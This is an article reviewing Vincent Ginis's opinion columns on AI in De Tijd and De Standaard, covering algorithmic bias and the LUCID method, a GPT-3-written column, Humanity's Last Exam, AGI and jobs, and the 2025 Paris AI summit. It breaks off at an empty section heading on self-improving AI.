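# Vincent Ginis's columns on AI risk in the Belgian press

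## Who Vincent Ginis is, and his 2022 columns in De Tijd

Vincent Ginis is a professor of mathematics, physics and artificial intelligence at the Dutch-language Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and a visiting professor at Harvard University. Since 2022 he has written opinion pieces on AI, in Dutch, as a guest rather than a regular columnist. They have appeared in two Belgian newspapers, the business and financial daily De Tijd and De Standaard, a general-interest daily from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north. De Tijd published two of them in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. These are much calmer than his later pieces, in which he warns about AI safety and says that artificial general intelligence (AI that does any cognitive task at a computer screen at least as well as a human) is already here.

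### From photonics to language models

Ginis trained as an engineer in photonics, the science and technology of light. His 2009 master's thesis, listed on the VUB's research portal, was about metamaterials, artificial structures that steer light in ways ordinary materials do not. He received his doctorate in 2014 and was co-president of the Young Academy of Belgium from 2019 to 2021. His research group, the Data Analytics Lab, works at the intersection of physics, information theory and data analysis. Its website, named VUB Data Lab, also reprints his opinion pieces.

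In 2020 he decided to study large language models, "then still a niche field", as he told the VUB in an interview. A large language model is trained to predict the next word of a text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every word that could follow. Training runs through an enormous amount of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and computes again. A model that does this well enough can answer questions, write and program. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such a model.

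Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to compare such models. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, or once its questions have leaked into the training text. Goodhart's law, one of Ginis's stated interests, says that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it, and it clearly applies to benchmarks.

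He also advises the VUB's rector on AI. Sources give this role different titles: "artificial intelligence officer" in a VUB announcement of March 2024, Academic Commissioner for AI and Data according to the Pioneers Podcast, and Special Envoy in a later VUB interview. The best-known result of this work is an AI scan of 4,684 course descriptions, which looked for assessments where students could cheat by using AI. In February 2025 the scan flagged 54% of them. Lecturers then received individual advice, and a second scan some months later flagged 40%. These figures are based on how lecturers describe their assessments, not on counts of actual cheating. In 2026 the university awarded him the Silvain Loccufier Prize, which goes to researchers who combine scientific work with a commitment to society.

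### "Waarom de computer beter niet beslist"

The title means roughly "Why the computer had better not decide". Ginis wrote the piece with Carmen Mazijn, then a doctoral student in his group, and it appeared in De Tijd on 18 March 2022 (the date given on the VUB Data Lab's project page). It is about software that judges who gets a loan, an insurance policy, a job interview, a place at a school or, in the most extreme cases, parole.

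Institutions usually defend such software on two grounds, efficiency and equal treatment. Mazijn and Ginis grant that both have value but object to each. The software is efficient because the algorithm makes a first selection and people review only what remains. But no one reviews the people it rejects, so wrongful rejections (false negatives) go unnoticed, and with repeated use these errors become self-fulfilling predictions.

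Suppose, for example, that a company receives 1,000 applications, and 100 of the applicants would do the job well. Its software shortlists 200 people, including 70 of the suitable ones. Recruiters interview all 200 and discover that the other 130 were shortlisted by mistake. But the company never meets the 30 suitable applicants among the 800 it rejected, so it can't work out that the software missed 30 of the 100. Its records would look the same if only 70 applicants had been suitable.

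Suppose the company now retrains the software on its own files, and that 40 of the 100 suitable applicants had a career gap, including all 30 who were missed. The files then show 70 good candidates, only 10 of them with a gap, and list the missing 30 as ordinary rejections. A model that fits these records closely learns that otherwise strong candidates with a gap fail three times out of four. It may therefore penalize gaps more heavily and reject all 40 such applicants next year. It could even look more accurate than the old version when checked against the company's own files. The company could detect the problem by interviewing a random sample of the people it rejected. With 30 suitable applicants among 800, a sample of 80 would include three on average. Mazijn and Ginis do not discuss such checks.

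Mazijn later gave a similar example about policing, which the VUB reported. A force sends more patrols to the streets its software picks out, the patrols record more offences there, and those records go back into the software.

The objection is a little too broad, since it also applies to a tired recruiter with a pile of letters, who never meets the people he turns down. But software changes the scale, which is part of Mazijn and Ginis's reply to the equal-treatment defence. According to that defence, people judge one another unfairly, and an algorithm at least applies one standard to everybody. Mazijn and Ginis answer that an algorithm often takes too little context into account, and that its results usually don't show the gaps and uncertainties in the data. They add that a bias in a widely used algorithm can spread through a whole society, whereas the biases of many separate human judges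 would tend to cancel out.

Recruiters' errors cancel out when they are independent. If one recruiter distrusts people from Ghent and another distrusts people from Antwerp, an applicant can try elsewhere. But if most recruiters mark down the same foreign-sounding names, their errors add up, and defenders of algorithms have this kind of shared prejudice in mind. So the reply works well against a new or arbitrary bias that software introduces, but much less well against an old one that people already share.

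The column's main claim is that, behind the talk of efficiency and fairness, institutions also use opaque algorithms to avoid hard debates, and that this reason gets too little attention. Hiding a decision in software is easier than explaining it. Its example is a company that sifts applicants by their resemblance to earlier hires. The developer often cannot tell which patterns the model has picked up, and it may be going mostly by name or gender. Meanwhile, nobody at the company has to think about why one kind of experience counts and another does not.

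This is a claim about motives, and the column contains no documented case of an institution buying software to avoid an argument. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, whatever the buyer intended, the argument no longer takes place once the software is in use.

They want someone to ask whether an algorithm that judges people is needed, what it is for and whom it serves before anyone builds it. They think society, and not only the designers, should decide which personal characteristics it may take into account. It should then be transparent how the algorithm works, because in their view everyone has a right to a clear explanation of a decision. They point to the European rules then in preparation, which became the AI Act of 2024. They call on policymakers and citizens to embrace self-learning algorithms critically, and do not want to ban anything.

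### Looking inside the algorithm

Mazijn and Ginis were working on how to provide transparency for a model that its own designer does not understand. Five months after the column, *LUCID* (Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find out what a trained model rewards. Ginis is the paper's last author, and Carina Prunkl works on the ethics of AI at Oxford.

The usual tests of fairness look at a model's output. Statistical parity requires that the same proportion of each group gets a favourable decision. Equal opportunity requires that, among the people who deserve a favourable decision, the same proportion of each group gets it. There are at least 19 such definitions, and except in special cases they cannot all hold at once. The two sides in the American controversy over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, disagreed because they used different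 definitions. Someone has to choose between the definitions, and the choice cannot be made by calculation. This lends some support to the column's main claim, since it shows that there is a debate to be had, though not that institutions are hiding from it.

LUCID works from the other end. Ordinary training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Here the researchers keep the weights fixed and adjust the example. They start with 1,000 imaginary people whose characteristics are random numbers between 0 and 1. For each they compute how far the model's prediction lies from the favourable outcome, and in which direction each characteristic would have to move to bring it closer. Then they take a small step that way:

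$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \nabla_x\, \ell(s(x), y)$$

where x is the imaginary person, s(x) the model's prediction, y the favourable outcome, ℓ the distance between the two, and α = 0.1 the size of the step. After 200 steps they have what they call a canonical set, a crowd of people the model scores very highly. If the crowd began with equal numbers of men and women and no longer has them, sex made a difference to the score.

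They tried this on two small neural networks. One used American census data (the UCI Adult data set) to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In its canonical set, sex, marital status and family relationship moved away from an even spread, while race did not. Age, education and working hours all increased. The other network used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending within two years, and its canonical set shifted towards women and Asian people. On COMPAS, the output tests gave similar results. On the census data, the researchers report, the two approaches disagreed, most strikingly about race. The output tests showed the network favouring the categories "White" and "American Indian Eskimo", while LUCID found no favoured race.

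That contrast does not hold up in the 2022 version. In the table it is based on, the figures for the five racial groups are identical to the figures for five of the family relationships. "White" has the same 47.7% favourable predictions as "Wife", and "American Indian Eskimo" the same 38.6% as "Husband". The race figures cannot be right, because the same table gives favourable predictions for 24.7% of men and 8.0% of women. The overall rate must lie between those two, so white people, who make up about 85% of this data set, cannot average 47.7%. This looks like a copying error. The remaining disagreements are small differences in ranking. For instance, both methods put wives first among the relationships, but the output tests put husbands second, while LUCID puts people outside a family second. Mazijn and colleagues published the paper in June 2023 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference,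 a large annual AI meeting, and still reported that some of the biases differ.

The method itself has other limits. It needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, which rules out decision trees, a popular choice for this kind of data. It can also produce profiles of people who could not exist. And it has trouble with proxies, which are harmless-looking characteristics that reveal a protected one, as "husband" on a form can reveal a person's sex even after "sex" is deleted.

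In *LUCID–GAN*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2023) dealt with these problems by generating the imaginary people differently. They train two networks against each other. A generator creates people to match a given prediction, and a critic tries to distinguish them from real ones. This makes the generated people more realistic, and the researchers need only a sample of real cases and the model's decisions on them, not access to its inner workings. They can also attach a characteristic that the model never received, such as sex, and check whether it is unevenly distributed among the high scorers. On the census data, "White", "Male", "Married" and "Husband" often appeared together, which suggests several ways a model could discriminate without using sex or race directly.

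This second version is more useful for the column's purposes because an outside auditor could run it without the company's training data or source code. A rejected applicant still couldn't run it, because they would have only one decision to go on. Mazijn completed her doctorate on bias in AI in September 2023 under Ginis and the physicist Jan Danckaert.

### The column that GPT-3 wrote

Ginis's next column in De Tijd appeared within a month. Google announced its language model PaLM on 4 April 2022, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, two days later. Ginis writes that both happened the previous week, so the column dates from the week of 11 April.

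Ginis opens the column with the common prediction that AI will take monotonous manual jobs first, and asks what happens if it takes creative, cognitive work instead. As evidence that AI can reason, he cites a question that PaLM answered correctly: Trevor has driven to see the mountain with all the heads on it; what is the capital of the state directly east of the one he is in? A model has to identify Mount Rushmore, place it in South Dakota, and work out that Minnesota is the state to the east and Saint Paul is its capital. None of these names appear in the question. Ginis also cites DALL-E 2, which drew a dog chasing a cat up a tree when asked to.

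In its mild conclusion, the column says that AI may take over more jobs in writing, design and marketing, but that work that depends on human contact and empathy, as in health care and education, is growing, and people will still be needed to supervise and give feedback. It says readers should be aware but need not panic. Many experts, it adds, expect AI to overtake human intelligence eventually, though no one can know when, or whether we would notice. The last sentence discloses that the whole piece was "written entirely with the help of GPT-3", OpenAI's language model of 2020.

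Readers may not have noticed that they were reading a machine's prose, which is a neater argument than anything in the body of the column. A newspaper for business readers had printed that prose on its opinion page, in a piece about whether machines could do such work. The evidence is limited, though. "With the help of" leaves open how many drafts Ginis threw away and how much he edited. GPT-3 was trained on text older than either product, so he must have supplied the news himself. A short, balanced opinion piece, complete with the old joke that prediction is difficult, especially about the future, is also about the easiest thing to ask of a system that produces likely words.

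The device also makes it hard to tell whether the calm was Ginis's or GPT-3's. Ginis signed the column and presumably agreed with it, but GPT-3 would probably have written "no panic" on this subject for anyone who asked. The contrast with his later columns may therefore not reflect a simple change of mind.

The column's expectations about AI's ability to do creative work have held up very well. Drafting articles, making illustrations and writing advertising copy are now among the most ordinary uses of AI. On jobs, the column said only that losses were possible, with no number or date, so it could hardly turn out wrong. It also expected people to stay on as supervisors, which describes much present practice. The same division of labour exists in office work at Ginis's own university, where his team uses AI to prepare and summarise student appeals, of which there were more than 730 in one year.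 Legal staff check the summaries and a committee decides the appeals.

Education has turned out to be less of a refuge than the column implied. Ginis now uses a language model to go through the anonymised tests of some 800 first-year students and list their most common mistakes, which he could not do before. However, he also told the VUB that oral exams are enjoying "a renaissance" because teachers want to see how a student thinks, and that does mean more human contact.

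*Kan artificiële intelligentie een masterproef schrijven?* (Sanders, 2022), a master's thesis that Ginis supervised, is about whether AI could write a master's thesis. It dates from May 2022, a month after the column.

One more newspaper piece from before 2025 appeared in the popular daily Het Nieuwsblad. The lab's website credits it to Ginis and Floriano Tori, a doctoral student, though it reads like a reporter's article that quotes them. It announces a series of five talks for students starting that Thursday, and a press release from the VUB (2024) puts the first talk on 7 March 2024, so the article appeared that week. Tori wants students to be able to show how they used AI for each task, and teachers to set work that AI cannot simply do for students, for example by adding an oral defence. Ginis complains that everyone at the university uses AI and hardly anyone dares to talk about it.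 He would like students to treat AI as "a critical friend".

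## The column on Humanity's Last Exam and the interview on AGI and jobs

Ginis's tone changed in 2025. In late January, he and Andres Algaba and Brecht Verbeken of his research group wrote in De Standaard about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark released the week before. They took the benchmark as a sign that machines are overtaking people intellectually in more and more fields. In an interview with the VUB later that year, Ginis went further and said that AGI already exists for work at a computer screen.

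### An exam made of questions that AI got wrong

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built the exam with Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. Existing benchmarks had become too easy. The best models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, so Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked specialists for harder questions (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Each question needed a single short answer that a computer could check and a web search would not find. Nearly 1,000 people in 50 countries contributed, and they could earn thousands of dollars for a good question. The questions include translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and giving the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail.

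The organisers first put each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. They logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to human experts, who kept about 3,000. A revision in May 2025 cut the public set to 2,500. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether a model has memorised the published questions. The column discloses that Ginis's group supplied some of the questions, and the paper lists all three columnists as contributors.

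Ginis and colleagues were most impressed by how hard academics found it to think of anything AI couldn't answer. The figures support this, since the models eliminated about 57,000 of the attempts and the human reviewers only about 10,000. But some of those attempts may be versions of the same question, because contributors could reword a failed question and try again.

### Cats, dogs and mice

In the column's one example question, the reader must suppose that four sentences are true: (1) cats eat mice, (2) dogs are strict carnivores, (3) mice are really vegetables, and (4) dogs are really cats. The reader must then work out how many subsets of these sentences are inconsistent.

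Four sentences have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, counting the empty one. All four together are contradictory, because if dogs are cats, cats eat mice and mice are vegetables, then dogs eat vegetables, which a strict carnivore does not do. Removing any one sentence removes the contradiction. Without (1), no animal has to eat mice. Without (2), dogs may eat vegetables. Without (3), mice are meat, and without (4), only cats eat the vegetable mice. Smaller subsets are therefore consistent too, so on the plain reading only one subset is contradictory and the answer is 1.

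The instruction to suppose the sentences true complicates this. Sentences that are all true cannot contradict one another, so a literal reader could answer 0. But these four cannot all be true, and in classical logic anything follows from supposing that they are. The instruction is probably just meant to make the reader set aside real facts about animals. Three of the four sentences are false in real life (dogs eat plants too), and someone who counted every subset that conflicts with the facts would get 14.

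The answer 1 also requires "cats eat mice" to mean that all cats do. In ordinary English it is a looser claim about cats in general, so dogs could be exceptional cats that don't eat mice, and no subset would be inconsistent. Ginis and colleagues give no answer. The question hardly meets the exam's requirement that questions be precise and unambiguous.

### Scores and wrong answers

In January 2025 no model reached 10%. In a later version of the paper, Phan and colleagues reported scores from 2.7% to 13.4%. Low scores were almost guaranteed, because the organisers had removed the questions the models could answer.

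The models also gave their wrong answers with great confidence. A well-calibrated model is right nine times out of ten when it states 90% confidence, but here the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was over 80 percentage points. Selecting questions that models get wrong inflates this gap too. The gap is still awkward for the column, which offers the exam as a reality check for sceptics who dismiss AI as "hallucinating chatbots", because that description roughly fits the models on these questions.

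Scores then rose quickly. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions.

Some of the remaining errors are probably due to mistakes in the exam's official answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a team of experts. It found published evidence that directly contradicted the official answer in 29% of them (±3.7 points), according to a 2025 forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. FutureHouse blamed the incentives. Contributors earned money for questions that the models got wrong, and a model's correct response is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of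 "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Scale AI's own later check found an error rate of 18%, according to an update to the forum post.

The commenter Metacelsus gives an example of a trick question: which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002? The official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of its atoms, each lasting about a millisecond, and calculations suggest it would be solid at room temperature.

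Models did far better on hard mathematics. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. The leading models' remaining errors on the exam may therefore be due more to obscure facts and faulty answers in the exam itself than to weak reasoning. In 2025 the organisers described the exam as the "final" one of its kind. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan et al., 2026), published in Nature in January 2026, called it "expert-level" instead.

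Ginis and colleagues compare the experience to that of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer in 2016. But Lee played against the computer, whereas nobody competed against the models in the exam. Phan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the column's, that a significant gap separated the models from human experts. Both readings fit the evidence. The models were hard to stump because they knew more across all the subjects together than any one person. An expert on Palmyrene, for example, would probably fail the hummingbird question. But the models knew less about each subject than the right specialist did.

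Phan and colleagues also caution that a high score alone would not show AGI or an ability to do research independently, since every exam question has a known answer. Ginis and colleagues were right about where AI was heading, but later research results support them much better than the exam does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in black hole physics.

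### Does AGI already exist?

In the VUB interview, Ginis says he believes AGI is already here, because current systems generalise across domains, use tools, reason and correct themselves. These abilities are a much easier standard to meet than his own definition, which covers any cognitive task done at a screen. A system can have all four abilities and still fail at most of the tasks it is given. Ginis makes an exception for physical work, but his definition already excludes it.

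He also speaks of AGI as something still to come. "AGI is coming, whether we want it or not," he says a few answers later, and he suggests that people should perhaps agree today on what AI must do to count as AGI. He could coherently mean that AGI exists and its effects have yet to arrive, but he doesn't say so. He complains that sceptics "change the rules during the game" and dismiss each new ability once AI has it. Some do, and agreeing on a standard in advance would stop them. It would also stop anyone from announcing AGI too early.

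In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika, one of the exam's organisers, and colleagues published the *Remote Labor Index*, a test that comes closer to Ginis's definition. It gives AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

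By the standard of "any cognitive task", Ginis was wrong in 2025, and his claim would still be too strong now. The index leans towards work such as design, animation and architecture, and models might have scored higher on reports and spreadsheets. But they fall short at office work too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

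*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Mollick's description seems about right.

Maarten Weyn, vice-rector for research at the University of Antwerp, still considers AGI theoretical. In an article by Delport (2026), *The ABCs of AI*, he calls it "the horizon" and warns against confusing it with the tools on people's phones. Much of his disagreement with Ginis is about what "AGI" means. Weyn uses it for AI that would outperform humans in every domain, including plumbing, and Ginis agrees that AI can't do that yet. They also disagree about today's systems. Weyn finds language models useful for brainstorming but unreliable as sources of facts, while Ginis says ChatGPT is better than he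 is at virtually every intellectual task.

### Sudden abilities

Ginis bases much of his case on emergent properties, which are abilities that a model suddenly gains once it is large enough, although nobody trained it for them. His example is geolocation. ChatGPT can look at a picture of a patch of grass and name the place with what he calls superhuman skill. It is hard to be sure that nobody trained it for this, because OpenAI does not publish its training data, which may well include many photographs labelled with place names.

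Researchers have disagreed for years about whether such abilities appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues popularised the idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), with graphs on which performance stays near chance and then rises sharply as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. If a model must produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole number right with probability p⁵. When only a perfect answer counts, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, but there is no jump when each correct digit earns credit.

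But some jumps remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

The dispute matters less for jobs than for theory, because clients pay for finished projects and so judge them strictly. If every freelance project consisted of 20 independent steps, an agent that got each step right 83% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, and one that got each step right 96% of the time would complete over 40%. A steady improvement in the steps would look like a leap to the client. This supports Ginis's practical advice to assume that ChatGPT will soon be able to do whatever it can't do today.

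### Automating the person

Ginis grants that new technology has always turned out well so far. Some workers suffered, but the damage was local and temporary, and in the long run everyone became richer. He doubts this will happen again with AGI. Earlier industrial revolutions automated a task, he says, whereas AGI automates "the person performing the task". A weaver who loses his work to a loom can learn to do something that looms can't, but if a machine can learn any new screen job as well as he can, he has no screen job to move to. Ginis thinks plumbers and nurses are in a good position.

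Elsewhere in the interview he is less drastic. He says AGI will automate "bundles of tasks", while people will still understand context, coordinate with others and take responsibility. Programmers could help fit language models into organisations whose processes have developed chaotically. In his view, someone who does all this still has quite a demanding job.

How many such jobs remain depends partly on demand. Ginis gives the example of a baker who can suddenly bake a hundred times as much bread and soon runs out of customers. Journalism is partly like bread, because readers have limited time. Demand for supportive software or extra diagnostic tools may take longer to satisfy.

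The point is easy to put into symbols. Let each worker produce A times as much as before, and let the price fall by the same factor. If customers then buy A^ε times as much, where ε is what economists call the price elasticity of demand, employment changes by a factor of

$$\frac{A^{\varepsilon}}{A} = A^{\varepsilon-1}$$

If the price elasticity of demand for bread is ε = 0.2, an invented figure, and productivity rises by a factor of A = 100, only one baker in forty keeps a job. With ε = 1.2 for software and A = 5, the number of programmers grows by 38%. Ginis says it is not yet clear which case software resembles. But the calculation assumes that each extra program still needs some of a programmer's time. If AI replaces programmers entirely, demand for software can grow indefinitely without creating any programming jobs. So the baker example is useful only to the extent that AI does not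 replace the worker entirely.

The figures in the interview are weaker than the arguments. Ginis says that "current indicators" point to AI writing 90% of all code in 2025, but names no source. The figure may come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence about jobs, since a programmer who accepts AI suggestions all day still has a job. Ginis also cites "pessimistic voices" who expect half of all entry-level office jobs to disappear. Amodei is one of them, and an article listed on VUB's *In the press* page quotes him as saying this could happen within one to five years.

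Ginis also repeats a forecast, which he attributes to OpenAI's chief economist, that American GDP could rise by 10% by the end of 2026. He adds that this may be an overestimate, and it almost certainly is. After inflation, the American economy has not grown by 10% in a year since the Second World War, and it grew by roughly 2% in 2025.

Most estimates of what AI will add to the economy are far lower. *Conceptnota voor nieuwe regelgeving* (De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper for the Flemish Parliament, collects several. Simulations by the European Central Bank put the gain in productivity at 0.35% a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu calculates at most 0.71% over ten years. Even a study commissioned by Google forecasts that generative AI will add only 9% to Belgian GDP in ten years, which is less than the forecast Ginis relayed requires in under two.

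### What to study, and who gets the money

Ginis advises students to choose whatever interests them most and leaves them feeling that they have "become more human". Preparing for a career makes less sense if careers disappear, so he expects a return to something like the ancient Greek idea of education, which was supposed to bring out a person's potential. He considers art history a fine choice too, and mentions unnamed research in which people with that degree got better results from AI generators than people from more applied courses.

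Tim Brys, another AI researcher at the VUB, also wants universities to form well-rounded people, but he thinks AI often gets in the way. He told the VUB that taking notes, summarising and translating build the knowledge on which creative thinking depends, even though this work is dull and can look like something to hand over to a machine. Without that knowledge, he said, students can't tell when AI is misleading them. He sees nothing wrong with going back to exams on paper, even in programming.

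Brys argues for slowness more generally. He borrows the concept of "cultural lag" from the American sociologist William Ogburn, who argued that technology changes fast and that laws, habits and values catch up only after the damage is done. In the interview, Ginis tells people to prepare for AGI and does not ask whether it could arrive more slowly, though he discusses international rules elsewhere. Brys also cites Harvard Business School research at a technology company that gave its employees AI subscriptions. The employees took on tasks they used to outsource, worked longer hours and could not keep up the pace.

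If AGI does make the economy much richer, Ginis wants the gains to reach those who lose their jobs and society as a whole, not just "a club of multi-billionaires". He notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours a guaranteed minimum income, and says this debate is urgent. He does not suggest an amount or a way to pay for it. Funding it would be especially hard for Belgium, because much of the profit would go to American companies that it cannot easily tax.

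He complains that the coalition agreement barely mentions AGI. In April 2026, De Roo and four other members of the Flemish Parliament warned in a concept note, a document used to prepare new legislation, that Flanders was not ready for AI agents or AGI. They called AGI theoretical and were unsure whether the companies could build it, but thought it unwise to ignore the signs. They proposed a barometer to track AI's effects on the labour market, better internships and traineeships, and a pay policy that shares out the wealth AI creates.

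Flemish politicians had not been entirely silent. The Flemish Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in May 2022, and a concept note on AI, jobs and the economy followed in 2024. But the resolution was mainly about ethics and fundamental rights, and the note about growth and productivity, so Ginis had a point about jobs. In 2021, the Social and Economic Council of Flanders still expected people with little education to be the most vulnerable to automation, and a higher degree to offer the best protection. De Roo and colleagues now worry about graduates and first-time job seekers.

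## The column on the Paris AI summit and the warning about self-improving AI

A few weeks after the column about the exam, Ginis wrote about politics in De Standaard. *Is er iemand nog bekommerd om de gevaren van AI* ("Is anyone still worried about the dangers of AI") appeared in the week of the AI Action Summit, which brought government leaders, companies and researchers to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The advice in a 2022 column under his name had been not to panic, but he now wrote that the threat was real and that humanity was completely unprepared.

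### The comet and the summit

Ginis compares the summit to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which astronomers find a comet heading for Earth and the people in power ignore it because they care more about their political and economic interests. He admits he had expected opinion writers to overuse this metaphor.

Ginis cites two forecasts as evidence that something is coming. Sam Altman of OpenAI had reportedly told President Trump that AGI would arrive during his term, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field) by 2027. Amodei was more careful in his statement on the summit, which Anthropic published. He expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Both men run companies that raise money on such expectations.

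Ginis writes that AI safety used to be about risks to humanity, and he names three: millions of people losing their jobs, disinformation and manipulation on a scale that undermines democracy, and AI taking decisions that people no longer understand or control. He gives each risk a sentence and doesn't explain how it would come about, though he returned to jobs in the VUB interview, where he called the debate on a guaranteed minimum income urgent. Governments still talked about fundamental risks at the 2023 British summit at Bletchley Park, but in Paris they talked about who gets AI, who controls it and who is ahead.

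Ginis argues that such risks require cooperation because no country can stop the others from building a dangerous system, whereas geopolitical risks are "by definition" about competition. Once governments see AI as a strategic asset, they also treat AI companies as national assets, which leads to less transparency, less regulation and more deals behind closed doors. For a while, the technology becomes safe for the states that own it.

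He also blames scientists, because their disagreements let politicians pick the camp that suits them best. Some warn about criminals and authoritarian regimes, some about AI that acts on its own, and some about AI that becomes too intelligent, while sceptics underestimate what current models can do.

Ginis calls for people to pay attention and writes that the first step is to name what is happening. He proposes no treaty, institution or limit on what companies may build.

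### What the summit agreed

Ginis's claim that the summit produced "zero concrete action or consensus" is too strong. The final statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, lists 58 countries as signatories, including Belgium, China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted 61 countries. The signatories announced a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The International Energy Agency promised another observatory, for AI's electricity use, to launch on 10 April. Around the same time, the European Commission unveiled InvestAI, a €200 billion investment programme, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges* notes.

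Hardly any of this concerns the dangers on Ginis's list. The observatories do address jobs, but on disinformation the signatories promised only to "keep addressing" the risks to information integrity. They did not mention loss of control. They commended the earlier summits at Bletchley and in Seoul for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration on AI. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Stanford HAI quotes his opening remark that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. DW reports that he also argued that a country chains itself to a master when it partners with cheap suppliers from authoritarian states.

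The British reasons were nearly the opposite. In *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*, the minister Twycross (2025) explained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with harder questions about national security. Britain did sign agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. But within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is very close to the change of subject Ginis complained about.

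The column's introduction says that nobody at the conference was concerned with the dangers. That's wrong, and Ginis himself contradicts it when he writes that every camp of scientists seemed well represented. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions side events on loss of human control. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign such a vague declaration, and that Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". The complaint is fair about the leaders and their statement but unfair to many other attendees.

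The comparison with 2023 makes the Bletchley summit look somewhat better than it was, since governments made no binding commitments there either. But the United States, China and Britain all signed a declaration there acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the summit led to a joint scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it, and 96 experts contributed. They published it on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

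That report bears directly on the charge against scientists, but Ginis doesn't mention it. The experts agreed on a list of risks that covers misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society such as unemployment. They also agreed that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but disagreed about whether later systems might do so within several years. Some found it implausible, some likely, and some improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Three of the camps Ginis describes are compatible, since someone can worry about both criminals and autonomous AI, and testing models before release helps with both. The disagreement politicians can exploit is mostly the one with the sceptics.

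### When rivals cooperate

Geopolitical rivals sometimes cooperate on a shared danger. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and allow inspections, and it lasted three decades. Whether two rivals slow down depends on what each expects to gain and lose.

Suppose that a lead in AI is worth g to a country and that a catastrophe would cost it L. If it races while its rival holds back, it adds p to the probability of a catastrophe. If the rival is racing anyway, much of the danger already exists, and joining in adds only a smaller amount, q. When

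$$qL < g < pL$$

each country does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Take some invented numbers: g = 10, L = 1,000, p = 3% and q = 0.5%. Racing alone then costs 30 in added risk, more than the lead is worth, while joining a race costs only 5. The two countries could keep an agreement to slow down, provided each could check on the other.

But if the leaders also believe that p is 0.5%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and they have no reason to negotiate. The disagreement among scientists therefore matters more to the argument than Ginis suggests. There is no agreed figure for p, whereas the astronomers in *Don't Look Up* have calculated the comet's path.

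### AI that builds its successor

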